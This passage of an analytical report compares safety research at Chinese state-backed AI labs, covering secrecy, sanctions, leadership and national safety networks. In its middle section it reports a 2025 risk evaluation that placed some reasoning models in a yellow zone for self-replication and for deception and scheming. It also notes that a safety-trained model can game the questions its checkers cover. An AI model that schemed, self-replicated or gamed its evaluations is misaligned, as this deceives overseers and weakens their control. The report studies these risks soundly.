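Peng Cheng may have run such tests and kept the results secret. A lack of published papers is almost useless for deciding this. If *S* means that the laboratory does the research secretly and *N* that it doesn't do it at all, then

$$\frac{P(S \mid \text{no papers})}{P(N \mid \text{no papers})} = \frac{P(\text{no papers} \mid S)}{P(\text{no papers} \mid N)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(N)}$$

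The first fraction on the right is close to 1, since there would be no papers whether the research was secret or didn't exist. Someone who thought secret research unlikely before looking at the publication record should find it about as unlikely afterwards. Evidence of staff and equipment is more useful, because even a secret project needs both.

| Evidence | If the research is secret | If nobody does it |
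|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Posts for people who build or test AI agents, with vague duties or security checks | Posts for network, chip and range engineers |
| Patents | Some on harmless parts, such as resetting a test network for an AI agent | Patents on ranges and networks, with little about agents |
| Conference papers | Authors who used to publish on AI and hacking stop, or publish only small parts of their work | Authors continue to publish on other subjects |
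| Staff careers | AI specialists join, publish little and may move to military institutes | Few such specialists join |

The evidence from job advertisements is thin. Cary cites one, in which Zhejiang Lab sought applicants who could create cyber ranges. So at least one of the two laboratories recruited openly for security work, but building a range is different from testing an AI agent on it. Only a systematic search of patents, conference papers and staff careers could show whether they favour either explanation.

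Other public records suggest that Peng Cheng wasn't especially secretive about its security work, at least in its early years. It published the call for bids and the result for its AI range, and held a conference on cyber ranges in 2019 and at least one later. Fang's publicly available article on industrial control systems reviews the main ways of attacking them as well as the defences, so he evidently has some freedom to publish on sensitive subjects.

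But this openness has limits. A laboratory can announce that it has bought hardware for a cyber range without saying who uses it. A review of known attacks reveals much less than a test of which attacks a new AI model can carry out. Shenzhen's science bureau leaves classified projects out of its published budget, so any at Peng Cheng wouldn't appear there.

Secrecy also explains a lack of publications much better for some kinds of research than for others. A government would have good reason to hide a model's ability to break into power grids or a system that helps the military plan attacks, but little reason to hide a study of why a chatbot gives dishonest answers or a better way to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Chinese universities regularly publish work of the second kind. If Peng Cheng did much of it, some would probably be public.

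So, judging from incomplete evidence, secret research on AI-assisted hacking at Peng Cheng is quite plausible, but a secret alignment programme is not. Any secret hacking research might not be safety research anyway, because a team that measures a model's abilities in order to use them is developing a weapon, even if its methods resemble a safety institute's.

### Sanctions and foreign co-authors

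Sanctions could reduce safety research by cutting a laboratory off from foreign colleagues. Peng Cheng had many such colleagues before it was put on the Entity List. MERICS counted 556 AI papers that Peng Cheng researchers wrote with colleagues based in Europe between 2017 and 2022, or roughly 110 a year, since the laboratory started only in 2018. Joint appointments may account for many of these papers.

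The US listing can't explain the earlier gap. Peng Cheng had no identifiable key group on Concordia AI's list in the spring of 2024, more than half a year before the US decision. It had hundreds of papers with European co-authors by then, so a general lack of foreign contacts can't explain the gap either. Those contacts apparently didn't lead to an established group working on frontier safety.

The effect may have been larger since January 2025. The US rule restricts exports and transfers of goods, software and technology and doesn't mention co-authorship. But a foreign university may decide that checking each exchange is too much trouble, or that any link with Peng Cheng would look bad. MERICS presents the laboratory as an example of the "potential pitfalls" of working with such institutions. A count of joint papers from 2025 and 2026 would show whether foreign researchers have withdrawn.

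Peng Cheng's military ties probably hinder joint research on cyberattacks more than other joint research. A foreign safety institute would be reluctant to share its test networks with a laboratory where the PLA may practise attacks, since the tests could help the attackers improve. Dakota Cary, now a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations* that China now has both a system for training hackers and capable domestic models that anyone can run without oversight. This makes it more urgent to test those models, though it also makes cooperation with Peng Cheng on the tests less likely.

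Alignment research needs much less cooperation. Peng Cheng has its own models and Huawei chips, and its staff can read foreign papers and download open models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is one of China's larger safety institutions despite being on the same US list, though it did some of its safety work before the listing. Sanctions may therefore make Peng Cheng's safety research harder and more isolated, but they don't prevent it.

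### Zhejiang Lab's security work

Security work could explain the low output of both laboratories only if Zhejiang Lab also did a good deal of it, and it does do some. Cary includes the lab among the five Chinese ranges in his survey and reports that it worked with Qi An Xin, the company that built Peng Cheng's AI range, on attacking and defending industrial control systems. Zhejiang Lab also signed an agreement with a university at the National Cybersecurity Center in Wuhan to study how AI could find software vulnerabilities.

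Cary's evidence for Zhejiang Lab is weaker than for Peng Cheng. According to the heading of the announcement he cites, the Wuhan agreement was for a joint centre for graph computing, which analyses data arranged as networks. Finding vulnerabilities may have been only one of the centre's uses. He also says that Zhejiang Lab's key technologies were overseen by a committee with members from the National University of Defense Technology, a state-owned defence company and a Guangdong laboratory that appears to be Peng Cheng. But the notice he cites is about the mid-term inspection of a single research project, so the committee's role may have been quite narrow.

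All of this evidence dates from 2022 or earlier, and it is unclear whether the range survived the 2023 reorganisation. If the laboratory closed or shrank it, its security staff would have had more time for AI safety, but its best-known projects since then have been models for science and computers in space. Zhejiang Lab isn't in the January 2025 US rule, and no other listing of it has been found, so sanctions explain its small safety output even less well than they explain Peng Cheng's.

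## How Shanghai AI Laboratory came to do the safety work

Like Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab, Shanghai AI Laboratory is state-backed, trains large models and has moved into AI for science. MERICS's *Profile* of the laboratory calls it one of China's "New R&D Institutes", a label the other two use for themselves.

In October 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, searched public sources for government-linked Chinese bodies doing work similar to that of the American and British AI safety institutes. Its report, *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, names Shanghai AI Laboratory among the five most promising. But it describes the laboratory's main aims as supporting the Chinese AI industry and making technical breakthroughs, and says safety was not its stated focus.

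Shanghai AI Laboratory has a mission to help industry, yet it now accounts for about a tenth of the papers in Concordia AI's database, so founding missions alone can't explain the difference. The table compares it with Peng Cheng Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Peng Cheng Laboratory | Zhejiang Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated mission | Support for the AI industry, technical breakthroughs | Networks, cyberspace and computing | Intelligent computing, mainly for science |
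| Founders and funders | State-backed; sums unknown | Guangdong and Shenzhen; sums unknown | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba; current shares unknown |
| Model programme | Trillion-parameter scientific model, widely used evaluation platform | PanGu-alpha, Peng Cheng Mind | GeoGPT, Genos, OneAstronomy |
| Director | Zhou Bowen, since July 2024 | Gao Wen | Wang Jian, since July 2023 |
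| Director's public record on catastrophic risk | Frequent statements | 2021 article, 2024 safety forum | Unknown |
| Full-time safety staff | A named centre; number unknown | Unknown; no group identified | Unknown; no group identified |
| Foreign partners on frontier safety | Few by October 2024; later number unknown | None known, despite many European co-authors | None known |
| Security work | Tests of whether models assist cyberattacks; cyber range unknown | Large cyber range, military partners | Cyber range by 2022; current state unknown |

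The missing staff numbers are the most serious gap. A centre with 10 researchers would need a quite different explanation from one with 200, and no public information shows which is closer to the Shanghai centre's size.

### Benchmarks before the new director

The laboratory's safety work probably grew out of its general testing of models. It runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform that tests many AI models on the same sets of questions. According to IAPS, the platform includes safety tests from other groups, such as TruthfulQA, which measures how truthful a model's answers are, and Adversarial GLUE, which measures how well a model copes with input designed to mislead it. Once engineers have built a system that can run any model on any set of questions, they can add a safety test with fairly little extra work.

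The laboratory also wrote its own tests. FLAMES measures how well a model's answers match human values. SALAD-Bench includes questions about weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation.

Zhou Bowen inherited a safety team when he became the laboratory's director. MERICS dates his appointment to July, evidently July 2024. By then SALAD-Bench was public, and Concordia AI had counted a group at the laboratory among its 11 key groups that May. Shao Jing, the last author of SALAD-Bench, was later a main author on the laboratory's 2025 risk evaluation.

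The laboratory has used more than one name for this work. An undated web page describes Shanghai AI Laboratory's AI Safety Center as a non-profit research organisation that applies safety techniques from choosing a model's uses through training to delivery. The center aims to align a model's values as well as its behaviour, and to study how AI agents affect society. By December 2024, researchers were publishing under the name Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI, which may be the same unit or a later one.

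### Zhou Bowen and the 45-degree line

Zhou had been chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and later directed AI research at the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Neither job was in AI safety. He now also has a post at Tsinghua University, but his reputation in AI safety seems to come mainly from his time in Shanghai.

His best-known idea is the "AI-45° Law", which Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-45° Law*, presented as part of a roadmap to trustworthy artificial general intelligence. Zhou was one of the four authors. The idea is to imagine a graph with an AI system's capability *C* on the horizontal axis and its safety *S* on the vertical one. Developers should keep the two growing at about the same rate:

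$$\frac{dS}{dC} \approx 1$$

A line with this slope rises at 45 degrees. A developer that adds capability without safety falls below the line. Zhou doesn't want developers to work only on safety either, which would put them above it.

The AI-45° Law is a statement of priorities, not a scientific law. Capability and safety have no agreed units, and the angle depends on the units. If someone measured capability on a scale with twice as many points, the same path would rise at about 27 degrees instead of 45. So a developer can't use the graph to judge whether a particular model is safe enough.

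The 45-degree line may be quite effective as a management principle. The laboratory's main job is to build capable models, and the principle makes safety part of that job. An engineer who asks for computing power for a safety experiment can cite the director's principle. This is an inference, because no public document describes how the laboratory divides its budget. Xinhua Silk Road, in a promotional article, says the principle is being put into practice and cites work on software verification, which means checking that a program meets its specification.

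Zhou also took the argument to regulators in June 2026, when he wrote in *China Cyberspace*, the official magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), that the country should stop treating AI safety as an afterthought. He complained that companies build a model first and add the guardrails later, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026).

### The 2025 risk evaluation and SafeWork-R1

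In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. Most of the counts of Chinese safety papers also come from Concordia AI, which probably knows its partner's work better than that of Peng Cheng Laboratory or Zhejiang Lab. Its counts could therefore exaggerate the difference in output between the laboratories, though the difference is too large for this to explain all of it.

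The laboratory then applied the framework to existing models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines seven risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that runs out of control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each risk, it considers where the model is deployed, where the threat comes from, and which capability makes the harm possible. For example, a model that can copy its own weights to another computer is more worrying if its operators give it network access.

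Each risk has two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and developers can release it with routine monitoring. If a model is between the two lines, they need stronger safeguards and should limit its deployment. If it is above the red line, they should stop developing or deploying it.

No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were also in the yellow zone for self-replication or for deception and scheming. Chen and colleagues couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical weapons.

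The colours depend on thresholds the laboratory chose, and another institute might have chosen different ones. The cyberattack result is also out of date, since GLM-5.3 has now completed several attack scenarios in Irregular's tests. But the laboratory evaluated loss of control as well as misuse, and it was appropriately cautious about its weakest result, on biology and chemistry. A Tsinghua website's entry for the report claims that international AI safety institutions have adopted it, without naming any.

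SafeWork-R1, released the same month, was an attempt to make a model safer. The laboratory started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images, and trained it further by reinforcement learning. Several automatic checkers scored its answers on safety and other qualities, and the training rewarded high scores. The laboratory reported an average improvement of 46.54 per cent on safety benchmarks, with no loss of general ability.

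If that number is a relative improvement, as such figures usually are, a model that scored 50 out of 100 before the training would score about 73 afterwards and still fail more than a quarter of the time. The laboratory also chose the benchmarks and reported the results itself. A model can learn to do well on the kind of question its checkers cover and remain unsafe in other situations.

Shanghai AI Laboratory did this work on another developer's 72-billion-parameter model. Peng Cheng's engineers could have attempted something similar with Qwen or with their own model, Mind, which is almost three times as large.

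### What the directors knew and what they did

The 2021 article on artificial general intelligence shows that Gao Wen knew about the risks too. He also took part in a forum on frontier safety that Concordia AI held at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 5 July 2024. Zhou and Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known computer scientists to warn about advanced AI, also attended. The programme covered safety research, testing, guidance and international cooperation, and the participants discussed the limits of current safety methods.

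The directors of Peng Cheng and Shanghai AI Laboratory heard much the same arguments on the same day. A year later, Shanghai AI Laboratory had a risk framework, an evaluation in seven areas and a model trained for safety, while Peng Cheng had no known comparable work.

Zhou's public speaking may have contributed to the laboratory's safety work. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter article, includes him among the Chinese scientists most vocal on safety. A director who often gives talks on safety needs results to talk about, and his staff can see what will please him. The safety work may also have encouraged his speaking, since he took over a laboratory that already had a safety team, which gave him something to speak about.

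Wang Jian's record at Zhejiang Lab better shows what a director can do. The leadership began to reorganise the whole laboratory in the month he was appointed, and it had enough power to have kept one research centre for safety. Wang has made no known public statement about catastrophic AI risk, though this may only mean that nobody has gone through his speeches.

Leadership therefore explains the growth of Shanghai's safety work after July 2024 better than it explains how that work began. The earlier work more likely began because a team that tested models became interested in testing their safety.

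### The national safety network

China presented its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight founding members: Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, and two institutions that belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

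Six of the network's founding members are in Beijing and two are in Shanghai. Neither Peng Cheng nor Zhejiang Lab is a founding member, and there is no known announcement that either has joined since. The network held a large meeting in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, where CAICT, Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CCID and others released safety commitments for Chinese companies. IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) doesn't mention the two laboratories in its account of the meeting, but it names only some of the participants. The network's current membership list would show whether either has joined.

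The network's history makes it doubtful that its membership is an official list of who is supposed to do safety research. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents, credits the network largely to a few well-connected people who had long been worried about AI. They included Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, Xue Lan, a policy scholar there who also advises the government, and Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, became the network's public champion.

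At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists liked the idea of a national safety institute. Over the following months, groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to compete for the role. The founders brought several existing institutions together in a network, and the government didn't have to choose a winner. Singer and colleagues believe the network had state support, but they couldn't establish its exact relationship with the government. They think the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body, might be behind it. The head of one of the commission's centres later spoke at the July 2025 meeting, which is consistent with this guess but doesn't prove it.

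Membership also doesn't reliably show who does safety research. Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member because it had little connection to AI and had played only a small part in international discussions. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng directs and which appears to test Chinese models, was not on the list. Since the founders admitted CCID, a lack of safety papers wouldn't necessarily have kept Peng Cheng out.

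CnAISDA apparently brought its members little money. As of June 2025 it seemed to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. It gave Shanghai AI Laboratory prestige and contacts, but it can't have paid for benchmarks that the laboratory had published a year earlier.

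Even this international role may not last. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicts that a new international organisation, the WAIO, will replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

### Standards and the 2026 framework

The state's influence is clearer in standards. Zhou chairs the standards working group on AI safety, which first met in 2026. Through its vice-chairs, the group can share Shanghai's ideas about risk with the bodies that test and police AI systems. Zhou's appointment is official recognition, but it came about two years after Concordia AI first counted a key group at the laboratory, so it looks more like a result of the safety work than its cause.

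Shanghai's researchers had already helped explain official policy. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw the framework as showing growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. Wang Yingchun, one of Zhou's co-authors on the 45-degree paper, wrote a commentary on the framework for the CAC's website. According to China Daily, he welcomed a shift from only preventing risks to keeping people in control of the technology.

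The third version appeared on 14 September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists preventing loss of control among its principles and warns that AI systems have begun to speed up their own improvement. It also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", so it does not put safety above development.

Much of the new material is about AI agents. The framework recommends giving each agent its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and requiring a person to approve risky actions. It also recommends that operators cancel a retired agent's credentials and shut down any leftover processes. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, compares these measures to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff. The measures are familiar in network security, so Peng Cheng's security staff would have been well qualified to help.

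Peng Cheng, Zhejiang Lab and Shanghai AI Laboratory may have helped write the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, but this is unconfirmed. OhmyNews reports that TC260 organised 26 research institutes, universities and companies to write it. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names only two of them, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a data and technology centre of the CAC. Any of the three laboratories could be among the other 24 or so. The acknowledgements at the end of the framework's Chinese text are the place to check. If Peng Cheng appears there, it has done some policy work on AI safety that a count of papers would miss.

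The framework also has guidelines for the research and development of models. Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab both develop models, so the guidelines are relevant to them whether or not they helped write the framework. A national arrangement that left all safety work to Shanghai would fit badly with those guidelines.

### Assigned work or a speciality that grew

The division-of-labour explanation is that Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab publish little on frontier safety because that work falls to Shanghai AI Laboratory. Officials could have planned this, assigning safety to Shanghai and other tasks to the other two. Or the laboratories could have specialised without a plan, as their leaders and existing teams followed their interests and officials then turned to whoever already had experience.

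When authorities deliberately assign research to a lab, there is usually a record of it. The Zhejiang government stated what it wanted from Zhejiang Lab in a founding notice, and Chinese funders state what they want in calls for proposals. Authorities can also assign safety work explicitly. The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, led by the Institute of Automation with Peking University and Beijing Normal University, is explicitly tasked with advancing AI safety and developing ways to oversee advanced models, including superintelligence. Judging by its name, it belongs to the city's system of key laboratories.

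No one has found a similar instruction to Shanghai AI Laboratory, and IAPS didn't regard safety as the laboratory's stated focus in 2024. No one has found an order telling Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab to stay out of the field either. Such orders might be confidential, but China's leaders have openly supported AI safety, so they would have little reason to hide which laboratory was in charge of it.

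The duplication is also evidence against a plan, because an official who wanted to divide the work sensibly would be unlikely to have set up so many organisations to do similar things. Singer and colleagues report that CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI have all done substantial work on safety evaluations. Beijing has a key laboratory and a separate safety institute, and Shanghai launched its own safety institute in July 2024.

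In July 2024 seven organisations, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the government of Shanghai's Xuhui district, launched another safety network, the West Bund Dialogue on AI safety and governance. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *西岸对话* (2024) lists 22 further supporters. They include Huawei and Tencent's research institute, both from Shenzhen, and the research institute of Alibaba, a founder of Zhejiang Lab, but not Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab themselves. Location alone evidently didn't exclude the two laboratories, since other organisations from their cities took part. Perhaps nobody invited them, or perhaps they weren't interested.

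This evidence supports the view that Shanghai AI Laboratory came to specialise in safety without a plan, rather than by deliberate assignment. The order of events is documented. The laboratory had a safety team by spring 2024, a director who championed the subject from July, a place in the national network in February 2025 and the chair of a standards group in 2026. The sources don't establish that each step helped cause the next, but it is a fairly natural inference. Officials who need advice on AI risk will ask people who have already studied it, and each request gives the laboratory more experience and makes it a stronger candidate for the next.

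It is less clear that Shanghai's success kept the other two out. The number of key groups in Concordia AI's database more than doubled between May and December 2024, so plenty of other researchers didn't see the field as closed. A manager at Peng Cheng might still reasonably have thought that a new safety team would always come second to Shanghai's, but no one at Peng Cheng or Zhejiang Lab has given Shanghai's role as a reason for doing something else. Specialisation explains Shanghai's prominence but only weakly explains why the other two did so little safety research.

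### The Beijing Academy as a second comparison

BAAI is another state-backed laboratory that develops advanced AI and does safety work, but its contribution differs from Shanghai's. IAPS found some technical research there, but considered BAAI's efforts to bring Chinese and foreign experts together more significant. BAAI's annual conference had included a safety forum two years in a row, with speakers such as Stuart Russell. BAAI was also closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose first three meetings each produced a joint statement about the dangers of AI.

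Huang Tiejun, whom Logogram describes as the head of BAAI, wrote the 2021 article with Gao Wen. BAAI later hosted safety forums, and Gao's laboratory became known for the Cloud Brain.

BAAI benefited from being in Beijing, close to Tsinghua and the ministries, and its conference gave safety researchers a regular place to meet. Peng Cheng had weaker versions of both advantages. Tsinghua and Peking University were among its founding partners, and it has held its own conferences on cyber ranges.

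BAAI, a Chinese state-backed laboratory, has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. State backing therefore did not rule out foreign cooperation on safety, although BAAI, like Peng Cheng, is now on the US Entity List and may find such cooperation harder to arrange.

### How little four laboratories can prove

With only four laboratories, it is very easy to find a difference that seems to explain everything. There are just three ways to divide four laboratories into two pairs. If some irrelevant trait divides them two and two at random, it has a one-in-three chance of putting Shanghai and BAAI on one side and Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab on the other. Suppose that someone compares them on seven unrelated traits of this kind. The chance that at least one will match the difference in safety work perfectly is

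$$1 - \left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^7 \approx 0.94$$

Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI both have outspoken leaders, belong to the national network and are in cities where much of China's AI policy discussion takes place. These traits are related and may have encouraged one another, and the comparison can't show which contributed most to the safety research. The four labs also weren't chosen at random, since two were included because they are known for safety work and the other two because they are not.

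Comparing more laboratories would help. Guangdong alone has several other provincial laboratories, including Guangming Laboratory, which works on AI in the same city as Peng Cheng. If most such laboratories publish almost nothing on frontier safety, then Peng Cheng and Zhejiang Lab are typical, and what needs explaining is why Shanghai AI Laboratory differs from them.

Comparing a single laboratory before and after a change of director would be more informative still, because its city, founders and legal form stay the same. Zhejiang Lab changed directors in July 2023 and Shanghai AI Laboratory a year later. Counting each laboratory's safety papers in the two years before and the two years after the change, with papers assigned by their authors' main posts, would give a much better idea of how much a director matters.
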